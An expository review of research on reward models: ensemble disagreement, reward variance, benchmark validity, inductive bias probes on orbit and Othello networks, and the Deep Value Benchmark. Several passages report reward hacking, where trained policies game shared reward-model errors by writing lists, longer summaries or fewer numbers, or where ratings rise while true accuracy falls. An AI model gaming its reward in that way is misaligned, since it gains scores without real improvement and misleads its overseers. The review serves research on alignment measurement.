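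Two of the tasks used human preferences, one over summaries of Reddit posts and the other over replies from a helpful assistant. The third task was to judge whether a summary is consistent with its source. For that task, the models learned from labels on single examples instead of comparisons. The table gives the average in-distribution accuracy of each set of 25 models, with the standard deviation across the set.

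| Parameters | Reddit summaries | Helpful replies | Factual consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million | 65.8% ± 0.3 | 66.7% ± 0.7 | 86.7% ± 0.9 |
| 770 million | 69.3% ± 0.7 | 68.5% ± 0.4 | 88.3% ± 1.2 |
| 3 billion | 71.4% ± 0.8 | 69.2% ± 0.6 | 91.3% ± 0.5 |

With spreads this small, a developer would have little reason to pick one model in a set over another. But the models diverged in best-of-n selection, where a policy generates n responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one that the reward model scores highest. With n = 16, two reward models from different pretraining runs gave their highest scores to different responses more than half the time on both preference tasks, at every size.

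Some of that disagreement is harmless, since two of the 16 responses may be about equally good. It is more worrying that each reward model scored its own picks higher than the other models did. This is expected, because choosing the highest-scoring response tends to favor responses that the model overrates. Reward models from the same pretraining run shared part of the overestimate. Those from other runs scored the picks significantly lower, and using larger models did not close the gap.

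Reinforcement learning repeats this selection over many steps, so the policy becomes tuned to the particular reward model that trains it. The researchers sampled responses to the same prompts at intervals during training and compared how pairs of reward models ranked them. Agreement fell as training went on, especially when the penalty for drifting from the reference model was weak. Agreement was lower throughout for pairs from different pretraining runs.

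None of these models was close to perfect on the preference tasks, partly because people disagree with each other. So the experiment shows that models with nearly equal accuracy can have different reward functions, but not how much perfectly accurate models could differ. The red cube example is better evidence on that point because its reward model made no in-distribution errors.

### What averaging removes

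If reward models make different mistakes, averaging their scores should cancel some of those mistakes. *Helping or Herding?* tested this with ensembles of five reward models. The researchers used the largest reward models for best-of-n selection on Reddit summaries, and a still larger model judged the results. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat the original policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. The rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared a pretraining run, and to 90% with one whose members came from five different pretraining runs.

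Averaging reward models has limited benefit because it doesn't reduce the error they share. Suppose each model's score for a response is off by the sum of two independent errors, one shared by all the models and one specific to that model, each with a standard deviation of 1. A single model's total error then has a standard deviation of about 1.41. Averaging five models reduces this to 1.10, and averaging a thousand reduces it to almost exactly 1, which is the shared error alone. A policy that optimizes the average will favor responses for which that error is large and positive.

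This seems to be what happened in the reinforcement learning experiments. In the preference data, only about 8% of both the chosen and the rejected assistant replies were in list format. After training on the ensemble's scores, about half of the policy's replies were lists. Reddit summaries doubled in length, although the summaries people preferred were only slightly longer than those they rejected. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote shorter summaries with fewer numbers, which is an easy way to avoid contradicting the source.

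The ensemble gave no warning because its members agreed. The paper cites earlier findings that ensembles estimate uncertainty well where the data make a decision a close call, but underestimate it far from the data, where all the members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that when the members of an ensemble have no systematic bias, the policy trained on the ensemble approaches the best achievable true reward as the number of members n grows. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. But the paper notes that developers often fine-tune all the members from one base model, which can give them correlated errors.

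Using base models from different developers may not be enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a policy learned grade-school mathematics from the average rating of four evaluators built on Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral models. Its accuracy improved at first, but with more training, accuracy fell while the average rating kept rising.

### Why an accurate reward model can teach slowly

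A policy can also turn out badly for a reason unrelated to wrong values. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) trace such failures to reward variance, which is how widely a reward model's scores differ across the responses a given policy is likely to produce.

Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad one equally often. If the reward model scores them 1 and 0, the variance is 0.25. If it scores them 0.51 and 0.49, the variance is 0.0001. Both sets of scores rank the answers correctly, but with the second set, the first training step pushes the policy towards the good answer only a fiftieth as hard. Multiplying the scores by 50 would fix this example, but it would not be practical for a reward model whose large differences are all between responses that the policy almost never gives. A reward model can therefore work well for one policy and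 poorly for another.

Razin and colleagues prove a lower bound on the time needed to gain a given amount of reward. The bound grows as the variance shrinks, rising by a factor of 10 when the variance falls by a factor of 1,000. They also prove, for a simplified policy, that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong. The inaccurate model only has to score one good answer far above all the others. With 1,000 possible answers, it could then rank as few as 0.2% of the pairs correctly, and training would still be fast.

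In their experiments, the researchers used an existing reward model as the "ground truth" and trained others to predict its choices. These differed in how many of their training comparisons involved the policy's own outputs rather than other models' outputs. Another reward model ranked outputs in the same order as the ground truth but gave them scores that were closer together. The table shows some of these reward models, with all scores on a common scale.

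| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other models' outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained only on the policy's outputs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Trained on half of each | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Trained only on other models' outputs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Ground truth, squeezed together | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Ground truth | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

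Training on the squeezed model raised the true reward more slowly than training on less accurate models did. Early in training, one of the imperfect models led to a higher true reward than the ground truth did. That advantage is temporary, since the true reward levels off sooner under an imperfect model and may then decline.

During training, a reward model's accuracy matters only on the policy's own outputs, because those are the only responses it scores. Of the three imperfect models, the one trained only on other models' outputs would look best on an ordinary benchmark, but it was the least accurate on the policy's outputs. Razin and colleagues report that reward models like this train policies poorly and tend to cause reward hacking, in which the policy gets higher scores without getting better. Their experiment cannot show how much of this is due to accuracy, because reward variance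 fell along with accuracy on the policy's outputs. Neither kind of accuracy predicted the gain in true reward on its own. The correlations were negative, partly because the comparison included the squeezed model. The gain's correlation was 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy.

The squeezed model ranks every pair correctly, and Razin and colleagues point out that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-n selection. Its weakness is that a policy learns from it slowly, which does not show that it has the wrong values. A reward model with low accuracy on the policy's own outputs has a different fault, because it ranks worse responses above better ones.

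An error in a reward model can also improve training. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) simulate a policy whose best answer is worth 1, whose mediocre answer is worth 0.8 and whose other answers are worth −1. If the policy starts out much likelier to give the mediocre answer than the best one, training increases the probability of the mediocre answer and stalls there. If the reward model wrongly scores the mediocre answer at −1, the policy moves straight to the best one. Such a reward model would badly misrepresent what people think of the mediocre answer, so the quality of the trained policy is an imperfect test of whether the reward model represents people's values correctly.

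### What benchmarks predict

Developers usually choose reward models by their scores on public benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark of 1,865 prompts, most of them previously unpublished questions from real users. In five of its six areas, the reward model must score one good response above three bad ones, so guessing would succeed 25% of the time. The sixth tests questions with several right answers, such as naming a color of the rainbow. Leading models scored about 20 points lower on it than on the original RewardBench.

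The best model in the paper's table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 84.1 overall. It scored 98.4% on recognizing answers that address the question and 96.7% on safety, but only 66.3% on precise instructions such as "Answer without the letter u". The table predates the strongest current language models, but small judges from late 2026 still score low on precise instructions. The one in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) scored 55.0%, and *BiArbiter* (2026) scored 44.4%.

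RM-Bench deliberately includes hard items in which the worse answer has the more appealing style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) reports that Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 gets 88.9% of the easy items right and 42.1% of the hard ones, which is worse than guessing. The newer Skywork-Reward-V2-Qwen3-8B gets 91.9% and 70.1%.

*RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) tests whether reward models adjust to what a user asks for. Language models wrote four responses to each question in different styles, then wrote a separate prompt to suit each response. For a question about armed robbery, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition and another for an explanation that would suit a workshop for teenagers. The best of 24 reward models picked the matching response from the set of four in 49.27% of cases. The best pairwise accuracy was 69.97%. People checked only a fifth of the items, so some of the measured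 errors may come from flaws in the benchmark.

How well these scores predict the resulting policy's quality depends on how the developer uses the reward model. Malik and colleagues had 113 reward models each choose the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests. Benchmark scores had a correlation of 0.87 with the quality of the chosen responses. The link was weak when they used 17 reward models to train policies with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but reward models with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Policies performed much worse when the reward model and the policy came from different base models or were trained on different kinds of prompts, which made some of the top-scoring reward models of little use for PPO training.

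A likely explanation for the contrast is that best-of-16 selection can make a response at most 16 times as likely as it was before, so the reward model is scoring fairly ordinary responses, much like those in a benchmark. Reinforcement learning has no such limit and can make the policy produce responses that no benchmark contains.

Other studies have also found that benchmark scores poorly predict the results of reinforcement learning. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench were associated with worse results after training. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each, and the correlation between the reward models' accuracy and the language models' improvement stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative. When they ignored errors that should do little harm, such as when the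 wrongly favored response still scores below the policy's average, the correlation usually rose but remained weak. In *R-Align* (2026), two reward models scored similarly on benchmarks, but the same policy kept improving when trained with one and collapsed when trained with the other.

In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories. At every model size, judges that reasoned before giving a verdict were more accurate than judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched comparisons, the policy trained with the less accurate judge reached a higher peak rating. With judges of 4 billion parameters, the policy trained with the reasoning judge peaked at 803 rating points and then fell to 501, while the other policy peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge also had different training methods, so the reasoning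 itself may not have caused the difference. The ratings came from another learned model, and a limited follow-up with a different rating model was inconclusive.

### How much agreement is worth

If two reward models rank a pair of responses differently, at least one must be wrong about which response most people would choose, unless people are evenly split. Disagreement is therefore a useful warning that a developer can detect without collecting human judgments, though it doesn't show which model is wrong. *Judging the Judges* (2026) cautions that discarding cases where judges disagree could remove those where a single judge correctly spots a safety problem.

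Agreement is harder to interpret because its strength as evidence depends on how correlated the models' errors are. Suppose two judges are each right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, both are right on 64% of cases and both are wrong on 4%, so when they agree they are right 94% of the time. If they always err on the same cases, they are still right only 80% of the time when they agree. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) measured an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading language models from different providers when they judged RewardBench comparisons. With that correlation, the two judges in the example would be right about 87% of the time when they agree. Pairing a leading model with a weaker open-weight one gave a correlation of only 0.07, though adding weaker judges does not always make the majority vote more accurate.

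Optimization weakens the evidence further, because a policy in training moves towards responses that all the members of an ensemble overrate. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that a feature that misleads every member raises the average score without causing disagreement. *Helping or Herding?* had a related problem with its evaluators. The larger T5 model that evaluated the policies was trained on the same preference data as the reward models, and it detected less reward hacking than a separate language model not trained on those data.

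If reward models were trained to rely on different features, as in Teney and colleagues' experiment, and still ranked new responses the same way, a developer could be more confident that the ranking did not depend on an arbitrary choice between features. But the models could still agree just because they all learned from evaluators who made the same mistake, such as approving the fake grasp.

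## A model that predicts orbits without Newton's law

Comparing reward models can show that they differ, but not what any of them has learned. A more direct test is to give a model a little new information and see how it extrapolates. Researchers have tried this on models that predict how planets move, where the right answer is known from physics.

In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler worked out that each planet moves in an ellipse with the sun at one focus, which let astronomers predict the planets' positions. Isaac Newton later derived these ellipses from a law of gravity. His law can also be used to calculate things that the ellipses alone don't show, such as how hard the sun pulls on a planet. Someone who correctly predicts the position of Mars could be using either Kepler's ellipses or Newton's law.

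In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a neural network to predict simulated orbits, then tested whether it had learned anything like Newton's law. They call their test an inductive bias probe.

### How the probe works

The researcher first postulates a state for each input, a summary meant to contain everything relevant. In the board game Othello, for example, the input could be the list of moves so far, and the state would be the resulting board. Different lists of moves can lead to the same board.

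The researcher then generates many small datasets in which the output depends only on the state. The simplest way is to randomly assign 0 or 1 to each board, with equal probability, and use that label for every list of moves that leads to the board. The researcher fine-tunes a fresh copy of the model on each dataset and records its predictions for other inputs.

Because the labels are arbitrary, a prediction for a board that is not in the dataset can't be right or wrong. The researcher looks instead at which inputs get the same prediction. Across many datasets, this pattern reveals the model's inductive bias. The probe has two measures:

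- Inductive bias towards respecting state (R-IB) is the chance that two inputs with the same state get the same prediction.
- Inductive bias towards distinguishing state (D-IB) is the chance that two inputs with different states get different predictions.

A model can score well on either measure alone without following the state. A model that predicts 1 for every input has a perfect R-IB of 1 but a D-IB of 0. A model that labels every input by coin toss has a D-IB of 0.5, the same as a model that follows the state perfectly, because both give two boards in different states the same label half the time. But the coin-tossing model's R-IB is 0.5, while the model that follows the state scores 1. Vafa and colleagues rescale their published scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

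### Good orbits and bad forces

Vafa and colleagues simulated 10 million solar systems, each with a sun and up to ten planets, and recorded each one as a sequence of positions. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next position. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation in position. Its mean squared error was about 6,000 times smaller one step ahead, and about 1,000 times smaller a hundred steps ahead, than the error from assuming that planets stay where they are.

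The researchers took the state to be the masses of the bodies and their relative positions and velocities, which are enough to calculate the next position from Newton's laws. These quantities vary continuously, so two inputs almost never have exactly the same state. The researchers therefore used a more general version of the probe, which checks whether inputs in similar states get similar predictions. They fine-tuned copies of the network on 100 datasets of 100 examples each, in which the outputs were simple functions of the state. They then compared the results with those of a model that received the true state. The network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in very similar ones.

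They also fine-tuned the network to predict the force on each planet. By Newton's law, this is

F = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and the sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The researchers gave the network 1% of the true forces for the planets of our own solar system, and its predictions for the rest were poor.

In a larger version with 10,000 solar systems, they looked for the law behind the network's predictions using symbolic regression, which searches for a short formula that fits a set of numbers. They did this for five samples of solar systems and got five different laws. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), and another to sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). Three of the five did not include distance, although under Newton's law doubling the distance cuts the force to a quarter.

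These formulas probably mean that the predictions followed no simple law, since the search returns a formula even when none fits well. The training data did not cause this, because a basic method that received the true state and predicted each force from the two most similar labeled examples led to Newton's law in all five samples.

Newton's law presumably appears many times in the training data of large language models, but this did not help them much. Vafa and colleagues gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the positions in five solar systems and ten force values for each, without mentioning that the values were forces. Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

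### Boards that allow the same moves

The same researchers tested several types of network on Othello and on a simpler problem called a lattice, in which something moves along a short line. In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa compares the lattice to a row of lily pads, with a frog that calls out "right", "left" or "stay" as it goes. The input is the list of calls, and the state is the frog's position. After training, every network's top prediction was a legal move 100% of the time on the lattice and more than 99% in Othello.

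The table shows the probe scores for two of the networks. The LSTM is a recurrent network, which reads a sequence one step at a time and keeps a running summary. The untrained versions started from random weights and learned only from the small datasets in the probe.

| Network | Lattice R-IB | Lattice D-IB | Othello R-IB | Othello D-IB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, untrained | 0.46 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 0.68 |
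| LSTM, trained to predict moves | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Transformer, untrained | 0.27 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.84 |
| Transformer, trained to predict moves | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |

These lattice scores are for five positions. The networks scored well with two positions, but their scores fell as the number of positions grew. In Othello, learning to predict moves did not make the transformer any better at treating move sequences that lead to the same board alike, and it made the transformer worse at telling different boards apart.

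Vafa and colleagues suspected that the networks were grouping inputs by which moves were legal next. On a line of five lily pads, the frog can make any of its three calls from each of the three middle pads, so a network can predict which calls are legal next without telling these pads apart. In Othello, too, many different boards allow the same moves. The scores support this explanation. The transformer's D-IB in Othello was 0.46 for pairs of boards with the same legal moves and 0.63 for pairs with different ones, and every other network showed a gap in the same direction. When the researchers fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often misplaced pieces but still drew a board with the right legal moves.

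*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn, 2026) traces this pattern to the training signal. A square that affects the next legal move gets a direct signal, because representing it wrongly makes the next prediction worse. Other squares get only an indirect signal, either because they matter to later moves or because the network uses the same weights at every move. The measured direct signal was clearly positive for squares that mattered to the next move and indistinguishable from zero for the rest.

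Something similar could happen in a reward model. If the more honest response in each pair of the preference data is always the more confident one too, training doesn't directly push the model to represent honesty and confidence separately.

A network that does not extrapolate from the Othello board may still encode it. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) tested this with a linear probe, a simple formula fitted to read a quantity from a network's internal activity. This is a different tool from the inductive bias probe. In an earlier Othello network, the linear probe identified whether each square was empty, held the current player's piece or held the opponent's with 98.6% accuracy.

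The two tools can also rank networks differently. On the lattice, the transformer consistently had lower inductive bias scores than the recurrent networks. *Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) studied a related task involving walks across a grid and found that a transformer computed the walker's state in a separate early stage, while recurrent networks predicted equally well without one.

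### Do the scores predict performance on new tasks?

If the probe measures something useful, networks with better scores should learn new tasks about the board more easily. Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned their Othello networks on three such tasks, including judging which player has more pieces. They combined the two measures into a single score, R-IB / (1 − D-IB), and report correlations between 0.46 and 0.97 with performance on the new tasks.

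However, the paper reports these correlations without their signs, and its tables show that networks with higher combined scores tended to perform worse. Much of this negative correlation comes from a single untrained recurrent network. Its D-IB of 0.99 gave it a combined score of about 23, while no other network scored above 5, and it was among the worst at the new tasks. R-IB alone predicts performance better, with correlations of 0.53 to 0.77 with accuracy across the three tasks. But there were only ten networks, and the transformer doesn't fit the pattern. Training it to predict moves raised its accuracy at judging who has more pieces from 75% to 96%, although its R-IB stayed the same and its D-IB fell.

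So the probe describes how a network extrapolates from very little data, but it does not yet reliably predict what the network can learn from more. The scores also depend on the amount of data. When the researchers increased the number of labeled examples from 10 to 500, the transformer's R-IB fell from 0.86 to 0.58 and its D-IB rose from 0.36 to 0.85.

An agent can also perform well with a poor model of its task. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) studied agents that learn to predict the effects of their actions. Some did well on simple control tasks, such as swinging up a pole on a moving cart, even though their predictions went wrong within a few steps. One agent also had components trained directly on reward, which made up for its bad predictions. When the researchers removed those components so that the agent planned from its predictions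 alone, the version that had learned from images did much worse on two of the three tasks.

### What changes when the network sees only two steps

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) argues that the orbit network failed because of three problems in how Vafa and colleagues set it up, and gives a fix for each.

First, the original network received positions as codes rather than numbers. Vafa and colleagues divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own code, which started out random. Neighboring bins therefore started out no more alike than distant ones, and the network had to learn which were close together. It learned this only roughly, which makes distances, and forces that depend on them, hard to compute. Liu and colleagues used continuous coordinates instead.

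This created a second problem, because small errors in continuous predictions build up until the simulated planet falls into the sun or flies away. The researchers fixed this by adding random noise to the past positions during training, so the network learned to recover from slightly wrong inputs.

With these two changes, the network predicted orbits well but still did not represent force precisely. The remaining problem was its context, meaning how many past positions it could use. Newton's laws need only two, as a standard approximation shows:

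next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

Suppose a planet circles the sun at a distance of 1, in units where the sun's pull at that distance produces an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. One step ago the planet was at (0.98, −0.20), and now it is at (1, 0). Without gravity, it would continue in a straight line to (1.02, 0.20). Gravity moves it 0.04 towards the sun, to (0.98, 0.20), which is correct to two decimal places.

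Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for force inside networks with different context lengths. The probe explained about 99.9% of the variation in force with a context of 2, and about 90% with a context of 100. For quantities that describe the ellipse, such as its length and width, it explained about 90% with the short context and 99.8% with the long one. The short-context network had learned something closer to Newton's law, and the long-context network something closer to Kepler's.

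Whether a transformer learns Newton's law therefore depends on design choices. But the network with the long context made better predictions, because an ellipse fitted to a hundred positions is less sensitive to noise than a force computed from two. A developer who picked the network with the lower prediction error would have picked the one that hadn't learned Newton's law.

The researchers could choose the right context because they already knew that Newton's laws need only two positions. *Where Structure Enters a World Model* (2026) describes a method that uses even more physics, by training orbit models to predict force, energy and angular momentum as well as positions. A developer who wants a reward model to learn people's values has no equally well-tested theory of values to build in.

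Liu and colleagues also used a simpler setting than Vafa and colleagues, with a single planet around a fixed sun and only one time step. They looked for a representation of force inside the network but did not test whether the network would extrapolate by Newton's law after fine-tuning on new data.

### Does fine-tuning erase what the probe measures?

Another reply questions the fine-tuning. Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *The Observer Effect in World Models*, repeated the orbit experiment and applied a linear probe to the network before any fine-tuning. The probe's estimates had a correlation of 0.91 with the true force on 50 sets of unfamiliar orbits. A linear probe applied directly to the positions reached only 0.45, so the network had computed something useful about force. After the researchers fine-tuned the whole network to predict force, its predictions had a correlation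 of just 0.05 with the true force.

They attribute this to fine-tuning on a small, narrow dataset in which every star had the same mass. Fine-tuning reduced the information about speed and distance in the network's deeper layers, but not the information about mass. On this view, the inductive bias probe removes some of the knowledge it is meant to detect.

Vafa and colleagues had already pointed out that a linear probe may be able to read several different states from the same network, but cannot show which of them the network uses when it learns something new. The two results are compatible if the network contained usable information about force and fine-tuning did not use it.

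The result after fine-tuning seems more relevant to reward models, because a reward model is itself a fine-tuned base model. If a base model represents honesty clearly but fine-tuning on a narrow set of comparisons overwrites that representation, the resulting reward model may not score honesty correctly. Probing a finished reward model would be harder, because the probe's own fine-tuning could damage a representation that the deployed model still has.

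### A toy probe for honesty

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published an inductive bias probe of a reward model. The closest work includes *EVALUESTEER* (2025), which found that reward models tend to favor style over values when the two conflict, and *Probing Preference Representations* (2025), which looks for six kinds of preference inside reward models. An invented example can show how the probe might work for values.

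Suppose a prompt has four responses, one for each combination of honest or dishonest and long or short. The researcher postulates honesty as the state, so one coin toss sets the label for the honest responses and another sets it for the dishonest ones. Each dataset labels only the long honest response and the short dishonest one. The table shows a dataset in which the coins gave 1 for honest and 0 for dishonest, with the predictions of two learners that fit it perfectly.

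| Response | Label in the dataset | Learner that tracks honesty | Learner that tracks length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and long | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Honest and short | None | 1 | 0 |
| Dishonest and long | None | 0 | 1 |
| Dishonest and short | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The two coins can land in four equally likely ways. Averaging over all four datasets gives these raw scores:

| Learner | R-IB | D-IB |
|---|---|---|
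| Tracks honesty | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tracks length | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The learner that tracks honesty always gives the two honest responses the same score and does the same for the two dishonest ones, so its R-IB is 1. It scores an honest response differently from a dishonest one whenever the coins differ, which is half the time.

The learner that tracks length gives the two honest responses the same score only when the coins match, so its R-IB is 0.5. Four pairs of responses differ in honesty. In two of them the responses are equally long and always get the same score, and in the other two they get different scores half the time, so the learner's D-IB is 0.25.

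The probe distinguishes the two learners without anyone judging a short honest response, because it only compares each learner's predictions with one another. In practice, a researcher would still need people to say which responses are honest.

*You Are What You Eat* (2025) gives a reason to expect learners of the second kind. It argues that learners can favor simple solutions over accurate but more complicated ones, so many datasets may lead to simplistic and dangerous substitutes for human values. Length, for example, could become a substitute for honesty because it is simpler to measure.

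A good score on this probe would show only that a reward model treats honesty as a relevant category, not that it favors honesty. In one of the four datasets, dishonest responses get a 1 and honest ones get a 0, and the learner that tracks honesty extrapolates from this just as consistently. Whether a reward model scores honest responses higher depends on the preferences it learned from.

### Someone has to choose the state

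The scores also depend on the researcher's choice of state. If the researcher in the example had postulated length, the datasets and predictions could have been the same, but the scores would swap. The learner that tracks length would get 1 and 0.5, and the one that tracks honesty would get 0.5 and 0.25. The probe measures how well a learner matches the postulated state, so it can't establish whether that state is the right one.

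In the orbit experiment, physics determines which state is right, because masses, positions and velocities are enough to calculate where each planet goes next. There is no comparable theory of people's values. Asking people what matters in a response would not settle the question, since they make mistakes and disagree.

A poor score is therefore hard to interpret. Suppose people care about both honesty and kindness, and a reward model has learned both. It might score a kind honest response differently from a cruel honest one, which would lower its R-IB when the postulated state is honesty alone. The model would look worse because it had learned more of what people care about. Adding kindness to the state would fix this case, but a state with ten such yes-or-no qualities has 1,024 possible values, and the networks' scores on the lattice fell with only five positions.

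Vafa and colleagues acknowledge that having to specify a state is a limitation, and they call for methods that could find the state a model is using. Until such methods exist, researchers can compare several candidate states, as Vafa and colleagues did when they found that legal moves described their networks' extrapolation better than the full board did. A researcher could similarly test honesty against length, reading level and agreement with the user. This could reveal that a reward model extrapolates by length, but it would miss any confound the researcher left out.

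## Testing whether models generalize values or style

In *Deep Value Benchmark*, Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) ran a test similar to the hypothetical probe for honesty and length. They gave language models a record of one person's choices in which a value and a superficial feature always appeared together. They then asked which option the person would pick when one option had the value and the other had the feature.

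In the paper's introductory example, a user of a healthcare assistant keeps choosing doctors who take time to explain treatments, even when this means a longer wait. By coincidence, all of these doctors specialize in family medicine. The assistant could go on to recommend any doctor who explains things well, or only family doctors.

### Deep values and shallow preferences

Ashkinaze and colleagues base their distinction on the philosopher Harry Frankfurt, who separated what people want from what they want to want. A smoker may want a cigarette (a first-order desire) and also want to stop wanting cigarettes (a second-order desire). In the benchmark, a deep value is something a person wants to want after reflection, such as being just, while a shallow preference is something a person simply wants, such as blue Skittles over red ones.

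The researchers add two other signs of a deep value. People who disagree about values tend to think one side is wrong, unlike people who disagree about candy. Deep values are also more likely to become part of someone's identity.

Frankfurt's distinction depends on a person's attitude to a desire, not its subject. Someone might be proud of their taste for plain speech but, on reflection, reject the respect for tradition they grew up with. The benchmark instead sorts desires by subject. Its values are six moral duties from the philosopher W. D. Ross, including honesty and not harming others, and five social values from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, including tradition and security. For the shallow preferences, GPT-4o generated 38 pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address, and the researchers kept 20 based on crowdworker ratings.

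After reading the definitions, 28 raters judged whether pairs differed in values or in shallow preferences. Excluding undecided answers, they agreed with the researchers' classification 91% of the time on the pairs used in the benchmark.

### One item from the benchmark

In one item, someone at a law firm chooses between two AI tools for legal work. The tools differ in whether they try to prevent harm or correct past errors, and in whether they send updates frequently or only when necessary.

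| | Frequent updates | Updates only when necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Prevents harm | The user picks this in every example | Option A in the test |
| Corrects past errors | Option B in the test | The user rejects this in every example |

The language model reads several of these choices and then predicts which of two options the user would choose in the test. In option A, which follows the value, the user takes care that messages do not accidentally hurt the team or its cases, and interrupts only when necessary. In option B, which follows the style, the user looks for communication errors to fix and often sends detailed feedback. The benchmark's score is the share of predictions that follow the value, so random guessing would score 50%.

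The full benchmark has 400 combinations of values, shallow preferences and settings, which range from healthcare to customer service. Each combination has ten test questions, and the researchers asked each question three times with different numbers of examples, up to 40. Each model therefore received 12,000 prompts, and the nine models gave 104,725 usable answers in total.

### What the models followed

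The models followed the value in 30% of cases, ranging from 23% for GPT-4.1 mini to 40% for Gemini 2.0 Flash. Showing them more examples did not help. They scored 31% with the fewest examples and 30% with 40. Larger models did slightly worse overall, but not consistently, as the smaller model scored higher in three of five comparisons within a family.

The researchers also tried two other prompts on a sample of the questions. One told the models to follow the user's underlying values whenever these conflicted with shallow preferences, which raised the score to 33%. The other asked for step-by-step reasoning, which lowered it to 25%. The models often mentioned the superficial features in their reasoning, so reasoning may have drawn more attention to them.

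The results varied more by value. Models followed tradition 51% of the time and universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) 42% of the time. Honesty and self-improvement scored lowest.

Different models also tended to give the same answers. If two models each followed the style 70% of the time but chose independently, they would agree on about 58% of questions, whereas the actual average agreement was 74%. Combining several of these models would therefore probably keep much of their shared leaning towards style.

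All nine models date from April 2025 or earlier, and as of December 2026 nobody seems to have published results for newer ones. *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026) provides the closest evidence. When GPT-5.2 and Qwen3-Max were told to favor a particular value, it became the model's top priority in all 20 combinations of model and value. This task is easier because the prompt names the value, so the model does not have to infer it. The older models could already do something similar, picking the matching option 95% of the time when Ashkinaze and colleagues told them which value a user preferred.

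### Why a low score is not an error rate

A model that follows style in the test is still consistent with all its examples. The score therefore measures the model's inductive bias, as the probe for orbits and board games does, and cannot show that a prediction is wrong.

This also explains why more examples made no difference. Suppose a learner starts with odds of 7 to 3 that the law-firm user cares about updates rather than harm prevention. Both explanations predict every choice in the examples, so the odds are still 7 to 3 after 40 of them. A single choice for which the two predictions differ would be far more useful. If each explanation gets the user's choices right 90% of the time, then seeing the user pick harm prevention with few updates multiplies the odds for harm prevention by 9, raising its probability from 30% to 79%.

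*Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations* (Si, Friedman and colleagues, 2023) had used the same design with GPT-3 models and simpler features, and found that the models did not always prefer the more superficial feature. In one test, all the positive reviews in the prompt were about movies and all the negative ones were about restaurants. The models usually sorted new reviews by sentiment rather than by topic, length or punctuation. When comparing two texts, the original GPT-3 tended to rely on superficial clues such as shared words, while a version trained to follow instructions relied on meaning.

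Si and colleagues also added examples that separated the two features. This raised the instruction-trained model's average use of features such as length, which it otherwise tended to ignore, from 31% to 52%.

The style in the Deep Value Benchmark may be easier to spot than the values. The prompt that generated the options banned naming the values but not the shallow preferences. In the law-firm item, every example includes how often the tool gives updates, while the value appears in more varied forms, such as avoiding pitfalls, cross-checking information or preventing problems. The rejected tool, which corrects errors, also sounds similar to one that avoids them.

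Ashkinaze and colleagues are unsure what causes the low scores, but they suspect that models have trouble inferring which value lies behind a set of choices. Models score high when the value is named, which supports this. A model might also detect both features and predict that the user cares more about updates. That could be a sensible prediction, since few people object to preventing harm or correcting errors, and many have strong feelings about interruptions. The researchers acknowledge that predicting the value-aligned choice is not always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw scores.

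### Would people do any better?

A comparison with people would help show whether 30% is low, but nobody seems to have given people the same unlabeled choices. In one of the benchmark's human checks, 20 participants learned which value a user preferred and then predicted the user's choice. They picked the option with that value in 91% of 200 trials. In the other check, 21 participants matched options to named combinations of value and style with 98% accuracy. These checks show that people can recognize the values in the text when they know what to look for, but not what people would infer from the choices alone.

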